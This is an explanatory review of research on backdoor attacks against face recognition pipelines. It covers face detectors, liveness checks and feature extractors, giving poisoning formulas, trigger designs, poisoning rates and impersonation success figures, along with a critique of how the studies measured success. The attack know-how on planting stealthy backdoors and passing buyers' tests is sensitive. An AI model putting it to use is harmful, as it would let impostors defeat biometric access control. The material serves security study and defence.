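# Backdoor attacks on face recognition pipelines through the face detector and the feature extractor

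## How a face recognition pipeline works and what a backdoor is

Face recognition software works out who a person is from a picture of their face. People use it to unlock phones and laptops, airports use it at automated border gates, and security camera operators use it to pick people out in public places. A modern system is a chain of steps called a pipeline. Several of the steps are deep neural networks, which are programs that learn their behaviour from many examples rather than following hand-written rules. One network finds the face, another judges whether a live person is in front of the camera, and a third turns the face into a list of numbers, which the system compares with lists it stored earlier.

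A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into one of these networks. The network works normally until a particular pattern, called the trigger, appears in the picture, and then it produces the output the attacker wanted. The risk exists because few organisations build every part themselves. Unnervik's doctoral thesis, *Performing And Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms* (Lausanne, 2024), describes how the cost of data, computing power and expertise has turned deep learning into a service that third parties provide, which leaves customers with less control and oversight. A buyer can measure how well a purchased network recognises faces, but has no simple way to find out what else it has learned.

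### One photograph through the pipeline

Suppose a camera above an office door photographs an employee, Anna, as she walks up. She is a few metres away, with her head tilted and a bright window behind her. Researchers call such conditions unconstrained, a term that *Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Face Detection* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) uses for pictures with large variation in lighting and pose, background clutter or motion blur. Anna's face could be anywhere in the picture, at any size and angle, whereas the face in a passport photograph is central, upright and evenly lit. The system therefore has to find her face and straighten it before any comparison makes sense.

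The face detector finds the faces in a picture. Le Roux and colleagues trained detectors that follow a design called RetinaFace. The software first resizes the picture to 640 by 640 pixels. The network then covers it with 16,800 predefined boxes of various sizes and positions and outputs 15 numbers for each box. Four of them fit the box more closely around a face, one is a confidence score, and the remaining ten are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of five landmarks: the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. Almost all of the boxes contain no face, so the software discards those with low confidence. It also removes overlapping duplicates, which leaves one box with five landmarks for each face. The confidence score determines whether the detector reports a face, and the other fourteen numbers give the location of the face and its landmarks. An attacker can therefore corrupt either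 whether the detector reports a face at all or where it places the eyes.

Alignment comes next. It uses no neural network, only a geometric operation that rotates, scales and crops the face so that the landmarks fall in standard positions. In the pipelines in *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of whole systems by largely the same group, alignment places the left eye 30% of the way across the target square and the right eye 70% across, both a third of the way down. In a square 112 pixels wide, that puts the eyes near pixel columns 34 and 78. Alignment removes differences unrelated to identity, such as the tilt of Anna's head. The aligner gets the eye positions only from the detector, so if those are wrong, it computes the rotation from the wrong points and passes a crooked face to the later stages.

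The next step is a liveness check, or antispoofer. It is needed because, as Unnervik points out, an algorithm that recognises real people well will also recognise them in photographs, in video frames and sometimes in three-dimensional masks. That is useful for sorting a photo album, but it could let an impostor open a door lock with a photograph of an authorised person. The antispoofer is a separate network that takes a version of the face 224 pixels square and outputs two scores, one for "live" and one for "spoof". If the "spoof" score is higher, the attempt ends there.

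Anna passes, and her aligned face, now 112 by 112 pixels, goes to the feature extractor. This network reduces the image's roughly 37,000 colour values to 512 numbers, called the embedding. None of these numbers has a meaning that a person could name on its own. Together they form a vector whose direction represents the identity. Developers train the extractor, usually with a large margin loss, so that pictures of the same person give vectors pointing in nearly the same direction and pictures of different people give vectors pointing apart.

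The last step is plain arithmetic. The matcher takes the new embedding $a$ and a stored embedding $b$ and computes their cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity}(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the value reaches a threshold $\delta$, the system decides that the two faces belong to the same person. The designer picks $\delta$ after training, based on the error rate they consider acceptable.

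This example uses invented numbers and embeddings with three entries instead of 512. Anna's stored embedding is (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the threshold is 0.5. All vectors here have length 1, so the similarity is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. Today's picture of Anna gives (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a match. Her colleague Ben's picture gives (0, 0.6, 0.8). Its similarity to Anna's stored embedding is 0.36, so the door stays shut. With a threshold of 0.3, the system would have let Ben in as Anna, and with a threshold of 0.97, it would have rejected Anna.

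### Enrolment, verification and people the network has never seen

The stored embedding comes from enrolment, when a person goes through the same pipeline and the system saves the resulting embedding in a database under their name. At every later visit, the system computes a new embedding and compares it with what is stored. In one-to-one matching, or verification, the person claims an identity, perhaps by showing a badge, and the system compares the new embedding only with the record for that identity. In one-to-many matching, or identification, the person claims no identity, and the system compares the new embedding with every record in the database, called the gallery. The chance of a false match grows with the number of records compared. If one comparison in a thousand between different people wrongly counts as a match, a stranger checked against a thousand records has about a 63% chance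 of matching at least one, assuming that the comparisons are independent.

Enrolling Anna requires no retraining, even though her face was almost certainly not among the pictures used to train the extractor. This is called open-set recognition, which means that the people the system is used on are different from those in the training data. Le Roux and colleagues describe in *SoK* how developers attach an extra layer with one output for each person in the training set, and train the network to pick the right one. In use, the system works with the embedding alone. Because the extractor has learned to map faces in general to a 512-dimensional space, a single extractor can serve an office in one country and an airport in another.

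### Backdoor, trigger and poisoning

Le Roux and colleagues date the first backdoors in deep neural networks to 2017. An attacker wants a backdoor to be both effective, meaning that the trigger reliably produces the chosen output, and stealthy, meaning that the network performs about as well as a clean one on ordinary pictures. Stealth helps a backdoored model pass a buyer's tests. In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) describe a customer who checks a delivered model on a private set of test images. The model performs as well as promised because none of those images contains the trigger.

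The usual way to plant a backdoor is poisoning. The attacker alters a share of the training images, the poisoning rate $\beta$, and leaves the training to do the rest. With 100,000 images and a rate of 5%, that means 5,000 altered images. Both papers by Le Roux and colleagues write the alteration of a clean image $x_{cl}$ in the same way:

$$x_{po} = (1-M)\otimes x_{cl} + \alpha\, M\otimes T + (1-\alpha)\, M\otimes x_{cl}$$

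Here $T$ is the trigger pattern, $M$ is a mask that equals 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\otimes$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. Outside the mask, only the first term remains, so the image is unchanged. Inside it, each pixel is a mix of trigger and original in the ratio $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$. For example, if a bright pixel of value 0.8 lies under a dark trigger pixel of value 0.2, $\alpha = 0.3$ gives 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.62, which is slightly darker than the original. With $\alpha = 1$, the trigger replaces the original completely. The papers call $\alpha$ the transparency of the trigger, which can be confusing because a higher value makes the trigger easier to see.

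The type of trigger depends on its mask. A patch trigger has a mask that covers a small area, such as a square in the corner of the face or a pair of glasses. A diffuse trigger has a mask that covers the whole face or region, and attackers typically blend the trigger in faintly. The standard example is a pattern of soft stripes that follows a sine wave.

In a poison-label attack, the attacker changes the labels of training images as well as the images themselves. A detector's labels are boxes and landmarks, so the attacker can add a box where there is no face or move the landmarks of a real one. For a liveness check, the attacker changes "spoof" to "live". An extractor's labels are people's names, so the attacker adds the trigger to pictures of many people and labels them all with one name. In a clean-label attack on an extractor, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of one person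 and leaves the name correct, so someone who inspects the data finds odd-looking pictures but no wrong names.

People easily confuse backdoors with two other kinds of attack. One is the adversarial example, which Sarkar and colleagues describe as exploiting the weaknesses of a genuine, unaltered model at the time of use. The attacker searches for a disturbance that already misleads the network, such as a pattern printed on spectacle frames. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first chooses a pattern and then has the network trained to respond to it. Replacing the backdoored network with a clean one therefore removes the backdoor, but it doesn't stop adversarial examples, because they work on clean networks.

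In a presentation attack, the attacker shows the camera a false or altered face, such as a printed photograph, a video on a tablet or a mask. This requires no mathematics, and the liveness check is meant to stop it. One incident can involve more than one category of attack. For example, somebody who holds up a printed photograph with a trigger on it, in front of a backdoored liveness check, is carrying out a presentation attack that the backdoor lets through.

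Unnervik also distinguishes a backdoor in a network's weights from malicious code hidden in the model file. Analysts can take code apart and read it, but nobody can work out the combined effect of millions of weights by reading them. A scan that finds no harmful code is therefore no evidence that the weights are free of a backdoor.

### What the attacker can do and wants

*SoK* considers an attacker in the supply chain, who can take one of two positions. In what Le Roux and colleagues call the black-box case, the attacker supplies or tampers with training data but has no influence on how the victim trains the network. In the white-box case, the attacker trains the network and delivers it finished, and can therefore also change the training procedure. For both cases, they ask whether a backdoor in exactly one network is enough to compromise a pipeline whose other networks are clean. They leave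 out pipelines with two or more compromised networks, partly because the number of combinations grows too quickly and partly because an attacker would have to corrupt several suppliers.

The attacker wants to impersonate somebody else, so that the system accepts the attacker as that person. *SoK* does not cover attacks meant to avoid recognition, as a person on a watch list might want to do. The trigger has to be on or near the face when the camera takes the picture, since the attacker does not feed doctored files into the running system. It also has to survive every step that follows.

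Most of the experiments in *SoK* concern the All-to-One attack, which has three steps. First, the attacker backdoors one network. Then an insider, someone with a legitimate right to enrol, enrols while showing the trigger. After that, anyone who shows the same trigger matches the insider's record. In the example above, suppose Anna is the insider and the extractor is the backdoored network, which has learned to map every face with the trigger to one region of the embedding space. Anna enrols with the trigger, and the database stores (0, −1, 0). Without the trigger, Ben's embedding is still (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its similarity to that record is −0.6. When he shows the trigger, his embedding becomes (0, −0.96, 0.28), the similarity rises to 0.96, and the system accepts him as Anna. The attacker did not need to know who Anna or Ben was during training.

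The need for an insider limits the attack. Somebody has to enrol with a visible or at least physically present pattern, which is harder at a staffed desk than through a phone app. A Master Face attack would not need an insider, because the triggered face should match many people who enrolled normally. In the older One-to-One attack, the attacker trains the network to confuse one particular impostor with one particular victim, and must know both in advance.

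### Why the early studies transfer badly

Research on backdoors in face recognition is older than research on backdoored pipelines, and most of it used a simpler task, in which the network assigned each picture a name from the fixed list used in training. In *FaceHack*, a typical example, Sarkar and colleagues used photo-app filters and natural expressions such as a smile as triggers. In one of their scenarios, set at automated border control, they added smiling pictures of everyone in the training set, all labeled with one target's name, so that the network identified anyone who smiled at the camera as that target.

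A border gate could not use such a network, because it would need an output for every traveller and retraining for each new one. In an open-set system, the person the attacker wants to impersonate was not in the training data and so has no output. The attacker therefore cannot directly train the network to classify a face as that person by poisoning labels. A backdoor has to act through the geometry of the embeddings, and success against a network with a fixed list of identities does not show that it can. Le Roux and colleagues make a second criticism in *SoK*, that most earlier work tested a single component in isolation. In a pipeline, the trigger has to get through detection, then rotation and rescaling, and then a network that checks for signs of fakery. Any of these steps can damage the pattern or end the attempt. The early studies do support the weaker claim that networks trained on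 faces readily learn triggers.

One early exception used open-set verification. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) summarises an experiment in which Guo and colleagues attacked a network that decides whether two face images show the same person. They trained it to output a match whenever one of the images showed a certain individual, who could then pass as any enrolled user. With 1% of the data poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, and the network was 94% accurate on untainted pairs. However, the attacker designed and trained the whole network, and the network itself made the match decision. In the pipeline described above, a fixed formula outside the network makes the comparison, and a formula has no training in which to plant a backdoor. The result therefore can't be assumed to apply to current extractors without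 a separate test.

### How researchers measure an attack

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which a single component does what the attacker wants, and its meaning depends on the component. When the attacker wants a detector to report faces where there are none, researchers use average precision, a standard score for how reliably a detector finds its targets, and treat the triggers as the targets. When the attacker wants the detector to displace landmarks, they count the faces whose predicted landmarks lie closer to the false positions than to the true ones. This criterion is lenient because landmarks that move just over half of the intended distance count as a success.

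The pass rate is the share of faces that the liveness check accepts as live. The system's owner wants it to be high for live people and low for printed photographs. A low pass rate among live people who wear a trigger means that the trigger itself looks like a spoof, which hinders the attacker. *SoK*'s tables for whole systems list 96.0% as the false rejection rate of one clean liveness check, but this is its pass rate, because Le Roux and colleagues report 4.0% false rejections for the same network in the detector paper.

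The false match rate is the share of pairs of different people that the system declares to be the same person. Designers use this rate on clean faces to set the threshold, but a stricter threshold also rejects more pairs of the same person. For the tests in *SoK*, Le Roux and colleagues used 2,048 pictures of live faces from 256 people, which yield 7,168 pairs of the same person and 2,088,960 pairs of different people. One clean extractor in *SoK* wrongly rejected 7.3% of same-person pairs when the threshold allowed one false match in 1,000, and 15.3% when it allowed one in 10,000.

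The false match rate on triggered faces measures the attacker's success. In an All-to-One attack, both people in a pair show the trigger, and in a Master Face attack only one does. A high rate is evidence of a backdoor only if the same network can tell different people apart when there is no trigger. One extractor in *SoK* matched 99.4% of triggered pairs because its training had failed and it matched everybody. For an entire pipeline, Le Roux and colleagues multiply the detection rate, the pass rate and the false match rate of triggered faces to get the survival rate.

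## Laboratory tests of backdoored face detectors

In 2025, Le Roux and colleagues built two kinds of backdoor into face detectors. The Face Generation Attack makes a detector report a face where there is only a trigger, and the Landmark Shift Attack makes it misplace the landmarks of a real face. All the attack results on face detectors below come from their group.

### How false annotations change what a detector learns

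A detector learns from pictures in which people have marked the faces by hand. During training, the software compares the network's output with these annotations and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *RetinaFace*, introduced the design that Le Roux and colleagues use, and they measured the difference separately for each kind of output. For each predefined box, the penalty is

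$$S + z\,(0.25\,B + 0.1\,P)$$

$S$ is the error in the face score, $B$ the error in the four numbers that fit the box to the face, and $P$ the error in the ten landmark coordinates. The factor $z$ is 1 if an annotated face lies there and 0 if not. (The original formula has a fourth term for the three-dimensional shape of the face, which a detector with 15 outputs per box does without.)

Because $z$ multiplies the box and landmark errors, a predefined box over background trains only the face score. Deng and colleagues decided which boxes lie over a face using intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A predefined box counts as a face if this value exceeds 0.5 for any annotated face, and as background if it is below 0.3 for all of them.

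This procedure does not check the annotations, so an attacker can corrupt any of the three outputs by editing them. To corrupt the face score, the attacker adds a face annotation on top of a trigger, which changes $z$ from 0 to 1 for the boxes there. Training then raises the face score of those boxes and teaches the network to fit a box and five landmarks to the trigger. Without the false annotation, the trigger would count as background and training would lower its face score. More than 99% of the predefined boxes lie over background, and Deng and colleagues trained on the background boxes with the largest penalties, which are those the network most readily mistakes for faces.

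An attacker can also falsify the box coordinates in the training annotations. Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), working on general object detectors in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, wrote annotations that give an object both a wrong class and a wrong position. Setting all four box numbers to zero makes training treat the object as background, so the detector fails to detect it. They also scaled each trigger to its object, because the apparent size of a real trigger changes with its distance from the camera.

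To corrupt the landmarks, the attacker changes their coordinates in the annotations but leaves the box correct, so the detector still draws a proper box around the face.

### Faces where there are none

The idea of making a detector invent an object comes from work on general detectors, which look for cars, people and animals. Researchers have studied backdoors in these detectors less than backdoors in classifiers. *DETOUR* (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of the task, since a detector has to locate objects as well as classify them. In an early study, *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) poisoned the training data of two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. In their "object generation attack", they blended a chessboard of 9 by 9 pixels into 10% of the training images at random places. They then added to each of these images the annotation of a person, 30 pixels wide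 and 60 high, centred on the chessboard, and left the annotations of the real objects unchanged.

Chan and colleagues counted a trigger as successful if the trained detector reported a person there with a confidence and an intersection over union both above 0.5. Between 95.4 and 98.3% of the triggers succeeded, depending on the detector and the dataset. Hiding a real person was much harder and worked in 55 to 80% of cases, even though they poisoned twice as many images and used a larger trigger. Their explanation is that a detector can learn to invent an object by memorising one pattern, whatever else is in the picture, whereas a trigger that hides a person has to cancel out the person's own features.

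Chan and colleagues also trained the backdoored detectors further on a different, clean dataset, as a buyer might do to adapt a downloaded model. The attack that made detectors report nonexistent objects still worked on 92 to 94% of triggers, while the success rate of attacks that changed the class of real objects fell to between 14 and 18%.

Le Roux and colleagues apply the method to faces. They overwrite or blend a random square of the picture with the trigger and add a face to the annotations. Its box matches the square, and its five landmarks are evenly spaced inside. The patch trigger is a square of random noise with a blue border. The diffuse trigger fills a square 64 to 128 pixels wide with faint sine-wave stripes. They describe patches covering 5% of the image area as stealthy, but in a 640-by-640-pixel picture such a patch is about 143 pixels wide, far larger than the chessboard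 in *BadDet*.

These tests score generated faces with average precision, as they do for ordinary detection. Suppose that a test set contains three annotated faces and the detector reports four boxes. In order of confidence, the boxes are right, right, wrong and right, where "right" usually means an intersection over union of at least 0.5 with an annotated face. Each time a box matches another face, software calculates the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that are right. The precision is 1 at the first two faces and 0.75 at the third, so the average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75)/3, or about 92%. A face that the detector missed would contribute zero.

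### Eyes in the wrong place

The Landmark Shift Attack is a backdoor on a regression output, which can take any value on a scale. Le Roux and colleagues put a trigger on a real face and rotate the face's five landmark annotations by 30 degrees. The patch trigger is a plain blue square placed randomly inside the face box, and the diffuse trigger covers the whole face with stripes.

They present this as the first backdoor on the keypoints of an object detector. That holds for detectors, but *Invisibility Cloak* (2024) had already planted backdoors in networks that estimate human posture, in one variant by moving all the body's keypoints to a single position. *6DAttack* (2025) used the same principle to shift the estimated pose of objects by chosen offsets. A rotation is probably harder to learn than a single fixed position because the false coordinates differ from face to face, so the network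 has to locate the real eyes, nose and mouth and then displace them.

An example shows what the displaced points do to the next step. Suppose that a face is upright, with its eyes at (100, 100) and (160, 100). The first number counts pixels from the left edge of the picture and the second counts from the top. The midpoint between the eyes is (130, 100), and a rotation by 30 degrees about it moves a point $(x, y)$ to

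$$x' = 130 + (x-130)\cos 30^\circ - (y-100)\sin 30^\circ$$

$$y' = 100 + (x-130)\sin 30^\circ + (y-100)\cos 30^\circ$$

When an image contains the trigger, a backdoored detector reports the eye on the left at about (104, 85) and the eye on the right at about (156, 115).

Alignment uses only these two reported points. The right-hand point is 52 pixels to the right of the left-hand one and 30 pixels lower, which is the slope of a head tilted by 30 degrees. The software therefore rotates the picture 30 degrees the other way to level the points, and scales it to fit the crop of 112 by 112 pixels. The reported points land where the eyes should be in that crop, at about (34, 37) and (78, 37). The real eyes end up at about (37, 48) and (75, 26), one 22 pixels higher than the other, so a face that was upright comes out tilted by 30 degrees.

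The formula in the detector paper does not specify a centre of rotation, so the midpoint between the eyes is an assumption in this example. Rotating about another centre would give the same tilt but also move the face away from the middle of the crop.

Le Roux and colleagues also trained a detector to swap the left eye with the left corner of the mouth, which worked on 78.1% of faces. If the mouth corner in the example is at (108, 165), the line used for alignment would run from there to the other eye, with a slope of about 51 degrees. The measured distance between the eyes would be 83 pixels instead of the true 60, so alignment would shrink the face too much.

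### Success rates

The most compact set of results comes from Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *Survivability of Backdoor Attacks on Unconstrained Face Recognition Systems*, which the group later retitled *SoK*. They trained RetinaFace detectors with two backbones, MobileNetV1, which is small enough for a phone, and the larger ResNet50. The backbone is the main body of a network and turns pixels into features. They trained on WIDER FACE, a public collection of crowd and street scenes, and altered 10% of the images for patch triggers and 5% for diffuse ones. The table gives the attack success rates, where $\alpha$ is the trigger strength.

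| Trigger | Generated faces, MobileNetV1 | Generated faces, ResNet50 | Shifted landmarks, MobileNetV1 | Shifted landmarks, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, α = 0.5 | 99.3% | 97.3% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| Patch, α = 1.0 | 99.0% | 98.2% | 99.3% | 99.6% |
| Diffuse, α = 0.16 | 76.6% | 87.7% | 87.3% | 0.6% |
| Diffuse, α = 0.3 | 92.8% | 96.7% | 92.4% | 97.5% |

On clean pictures, the backdoored detectors had an average precision of 97.9 to 98.7%, compared with 97.8% and 99.0% for the two clean detectors. A buyer could not have told them apart from this score alone.

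Patch triggers worked almost every time. The fainter stripe triggers did clearly worse, and in one case the attack failed outright. Le Roux and colleagues describe the 0.6% run as a network that failed to converge, but that network still detected ordinary faces with an average precision of 98.5%, so it had learned normal face detection without learning the backdoor.

The detector paper suggests why. Le Roux and colleagues tried poisoning rates of 1, 5 and 10%, several trigger sizes and four strengths of each trigger. WIDER FACE has 32,203 pictures, 40% of them for training, so 1% means about 130 altered pictures and 5% about 640. Diffuse triggers shifted landmarks consistently only at 10%. The *SoK* detectors with diffuse triggers were trained at 5%, which seems to be near the lowest rate at which these triggers work, and was too low for the faintest stripes on one backbone.

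A poisoning rate of 5% was enough for patch triggers to work. For each attack, Le Roux and colleagues selected one detector per backbone as the best compromise between success and stealth. These detectors had attack success rates of 95.5% and 96.7% for generated faces and 98.8% and 99.0% for shifted landmarks. At a poisoning rate of 1%, generated faces still appeared if the patch was large and clear, but the success rate dropped sharply when it was small or faint. Landmark shifts failed in every setting except one, a fully opaque patch of the largest size, which reached 58.1%.

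An attacker needs a few hundred altered pictures to move landmarks and perhaps a hundred or so to create false faces. Both numbers are small compared with a scraped dataset, but they apply to one detector design trained on one dataset. For several detectors, the two papers report landmark measurements that are identical to the first decimal place on the pictures used for the whole-system tests, although one paper calls the backbone MobileNetV2 and the other MobileNetV1. These are probably the same trained networks, so the agreement between the papers should not count as a replication.

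### What counts as a success

The success rate for landmarks favors the attacker because it counts any prediction that moves just over half of the intended distance. In the alignment example, each eye should move by 15.5 pixels, so a prediction that moves 8 pixels in the right direction counts. This means any rotation between 15 and 30 degrees passes, and a crop tilted by 16 degrees scores the same as one tilted by the full 30, although a liveness check or an extractor might treat the two crops quite differently.

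High success rates do at least reflect a backdoor. In the failed run, the faces carried the stripes but the success rate was only 0.6%, so the trigger does not disturb the landmarks much unless the detector has learned to respond to it.

*SoK* takes its reference positions from an older detector, MTCNN. On a set of 24,386 faces, Deng and colleagues found that MTCNN's landmarks were off by 2.72% of the face size on average. If the face in the example is 130 pixels across, the intended shift is about 12% of its size, so errors this small should rarely change the result. On the more difficult pictures of WIDER FACE, MTCNN was off by more than 10% for about a quarter of the faces, which makes the reference much less reliable there.

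The distance the landmarks moved is a better check. Le Roux and colleagues measured this on the pictures for their whole-system tests, which come from a different dataset. The average distance from the reference was about 14 pixels for clean faces, about 150 with patches and 126 with the stronger stripes, so these detectors moved the landmarks well past the halfway point. With the fainter stripes on MobileNetV1, the average was only 20, although that detector has a success rate of 87.3% in the table. If the landmarks on 87% of the faces had moved even half as far as they did with patches, the average would have been above 60, so the leniency of the measure can't explain the gap. Most likely the backdoor seldom activated on the new pictures, and the success rate from one dataset did not hold on the other.

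Average precision depends on the order of the detector's confidence scores, not their level, so a false face can count in full even if its score is so low that a running system would discard it. The count in *BadDet* uses a fixed threshold of 0.5, which is closer to what a running system does. Chan and colleagues also reported that more than 95% of their false objects had a confidence above 0.98. This suggests that the weakness of average precision matters little for this type of attack, though they tested general object detectors, not face detectors.

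Some scores for other detector backdoors have overstated the attacks' success. In *BadDet+*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) retested the *BadDet* attack that changes the class a detector assigns to an object. On one detector it appeared to succeed 99% of the time, but for 76% of the objects the detector also reported the true class in a second box. They found a similar problem with attacks that hide objects. Researchers had judged one such method by the fall in average precision, which duplicate and misplaced boxes can also cause. When Dunnett and colleagues counted objects one by one, the method had hidden only 29% of them on the same detector. They also criticise earlier work for testing triggers of one size or in one position. This criticism applies less to the face detector study by Le Roux and colleagues, who varied the size of the patches and placed them at random.

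The evidence that the backdoors are stealthy comes from easy tests. The test pictures in the detector paper come from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which most faces are large and clear. On the hardest part of WIDER FACE, which contains many tiny faces, Deng and colleagues measured an average precision of 91.4% with a very large backbone and 78.2% with a small MobileNet. *SoK* reports 97.8% for its clean MobileNetV1 detector, above the 96.9% that the large backbone achieved on the easiest part of the WIDER FACE validation set, so its test was probably easy too. Both tests could have missed a backdoor that reduced the detector's accuracy on small or half-hidden faces. That loss might matter for a camera over a crowd, though it would hardly matter at an office door.

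A test of the detector alone also covers only its output, a box and five points, but an impostor must get past the liveness check and the extractor too. After a Face Generation Attack, the liveness check has to accept a square of noise or stripes as a live person, and the extractor has to give two such squares similar embeddings. After a Landmark Shift Attack, Ben's crooked face has to produce nearly the same embedding as Anna's crooked face. An attack that succeeds against the detector 99% of the time can still fail if the extractor copes well with tilted faces and tells Ben and Anna apart, or if the liveness check rejects both.

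## Laboratory tests of backdoored feature extractors

The feature extractor produces the embeddings that the matcher compares, so an attacker who corrupts it can try to control directly which faces count as the same person. A corrupted detector affects the match only through the crops it passes on. How well an attack on the extractor works depends on the loss function used to train it.

### How a large margin loss shapes the embeddings

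The extra layer that developers attach for training holds one weight vector $W_j$ for each identity $j$ in the training set. For a picture with embedding $x$, identity $j$ gets a score, or logit, of $W_j \cdot x + b_j$, where $b_j$ is a constant. If the correct identity is $y$, the standard softmax loss for the picture is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{W_y \cdot x + b_y}}{\sum_j e^{W_j \cdot x + b_j}}$$

The fraction is the probability that the network assigns to the correct identity. The logarithm turns this probability into a penalty, which is 0 for a probability of 1 and about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5. Training adjusts the network to lower the average penalty.

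This works well for telling apart the people in the training set. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) points out that it is less suitable for recognising people outside that set, because the formula does not explicitly reward similarity between embeddings of the same person. The logits also depend on the lengths of the vectors, which cosine similarity ignores. Following earlier work, *ArcFace* therefore sets $b_j$ to zero, scales every weight vector to length 1 and scales every embedding to a fixed length $s$. The logit becomes $s\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the embedding and $W_j$, so only changes in the angles can lower the penalty.

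The final step is the margin, which artificially lowers the logit of the correct identity during training:

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(\cos(m_1\theta_y + m_2) - m_3)}}{e^{s(\cos(m_1\theta_y + m_2) - m_3)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

SphereFace multiplies the angle by $m_1$, ArcFace adds $m_2$ to the angle, and CosFace subtracts $m_3$ from the cosine. Each method leaves the other two margins at their neutral values, which are 1 for $m_1$ and 0 for $m_2$ and $m_3$. The best settings that Deng and colleagues found were 1.35 for SphereFace, 0.5 radians for ArcFace and 0.35 for CosFace. (The version of the formula in *SoK* lacks the logarithm, leaves $m_3$ outside the scaling by $s$ and swaps the names of the ArcFace and CosFace margins.)

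Suppose an embedding lies 40 degrees from the weight vector of the correct identity and $s$ is 64, the value in *ArcFace*. Without a margin, the logit is 64 × cos 40°, or about 49. The ArcFace margin of 0.5 radians adds about 29 degrees to the angle, which lowers the logit to about 23. The logit would be about 38 with SphereFace and about 27 with CosFace.

Now suppose that a lookalike's weight vector is 70 degrees from the embedding, which gives the lookalike a logit of about 22. Without a margin, the correct identity's logit is 27 points higher, so the penalty is practically zero and the picture has almost no further effect on training. With the ArcFace margin, the lead is just over one point. The correct identity then has a probability of about 80%, the penalty is 0.22, and training keeps moving the embedding towards the correct weight vector. The correct identity's logit returns to 49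 only when the angle between the embedding and that vector has shrunk to about 11 degrees.

In practice the angles stay larger than that. Deng and colleagues report that the angle between a picture and its own weight vector falls from around 90 degrees to around 30. The pictures of each person end up in a narrow cone, and the weight vector lies about 14 degrees from the cone's centre.

### Why a backdoor outlives the training identities

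In a poison-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training pictures of many people and labels them all as one identity, $t$. The loss treats these pictures like any others of $t$, so training pulls their embeddings towards $W_t$. Because the faces belong to different people, the trigger is the only feature that predicts the label, and the network learns to produce an embedding near $W_t$ whenever the trigger is present.

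When training is over, developers discard the extra layer, and $W_t$ goes with it. The response to the trigger remains, because it is in the layers that compute the embedding. Suppose that two strangers, neither of them in the training set, both show the trigger and that each of their embeddings lies 30 degrees from the direction $w$ of the discarded weight vector. With all lengths set to 1, the embeddings are

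$$a = \cos 30^\circ\, w + \sin 30^\circ\, u, \qquad b = \cos 30^\circ\, w + \sin 30^\circ\, v$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the directions in which the two pictures deviate from $w$. Both are at right angles to $w$, so the similarity of the embeddings is

$$a \cdot b = 0.75 + 0.25\,(u \cdot v)$$

In a space with 512 dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so the last term is close to zero and the similarity is about 0.75. Two ordinary pictures of one person, each 30 degrees from the centre of that person's cone, would give the same value, while two strangers without the trigger would have a similarity near 0. The matcher compares only the embeddings, so it classifies two strangers with the trigger as the same person.

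Identity $t$ is used only during training, to make the extractor give triggered pictures similar features. The insider who later enrols with the trigger can be anyone.

### Altering the training loss as well as the data

The first attack on extractors of this kind required more than poisoned data. In *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025) used existing backdoor methods for networks with a fixed list of identities, then tested the resulting networks on people outside the list. They used four recognition models, and their triggers included sunglasses, a hat and a red square.

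The methods worked in simple classification but did badly in open-set recognition. One ArcFace network, trained on 100 identities with a hat as the trigger, rejected 41% of ordinary same-person pairs at a threshold that allowed one false match in 1,000. At the same threshold, it failed to link the trigger to the target identity in 26% of cases. A similar network trained on only five identities rejected 98% of ordinary same-person pairs, and a buyer would immediately notice either network's false rejections.

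Voth and colleagues then designed a new loss for the attacker, the Feature Stabilized Trigger Loss. One part preserves normal behaviour when the trigger is absent, and the other produces the malicious behaviour when it is present. An attacker who can only add pictures to a dataset cannot use this loss.

### Poisoned data alone

Le Roux and colleagues tested whether an attacker needs that control over training. They trained five extractor designs on MS1MV2, a collection of 5.8 million pictures of about 85,000 people. GhostFaceNetV2 was trained with SphereFace, IRSE50 and RobFaceNet with ArcFace, and MobileFaceNet and ResNet50 with CosFace, so the designs covered all three margins. For each design, they trained a clean network for 120 passes over the data, then continued for 70 more passes on poisoned data with an ordinary large margin loss.

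In the poison-label runs, 5% of the pictures, or about 290,000, carried the trigger and the target's name. The patch was a square of random noise, 15 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner of the aligned face, covering less than 2% of its area. The diffuse trigger was a pattern of sine-wave stripes with a strength of 0.3. Le Roux and colleagues used seven standard test collections of face pairs, some with large differences in age or pose, and put the trigger on both faces in pairs of different people. With either trigger, all five designs matched 100% of these pairs in all seven collections.

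The patch result is stronger evidence of a backdoor than the stripe result. When Le Roux and colleagues simulated whole pipelines, a clean MobileFaceNet matched only 2.9% of pairs of different people when both carried a small noise patch, so the patch does little unless the network has learned to respond to it. The same clean network matched 89.6% of the pairs when both faces carried stripes. Stripes of this kind evidently make different faces look alike even to a clean extractor, so a high match rate with stripes does not show how much the poisoning contributed.

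This success seems to contradict what Voth and colleagues found, most likely because the two experiments used very different numbers of identities. Voth and colleagues' conventional attacks used between 5 and 100, and networks trained on so few people are poor at recognising anybody else. With 85,000 identities, the network learns to recognise faces in general and can learn the trigger at the same time. However, neither group varied the number of identities over the whole range.

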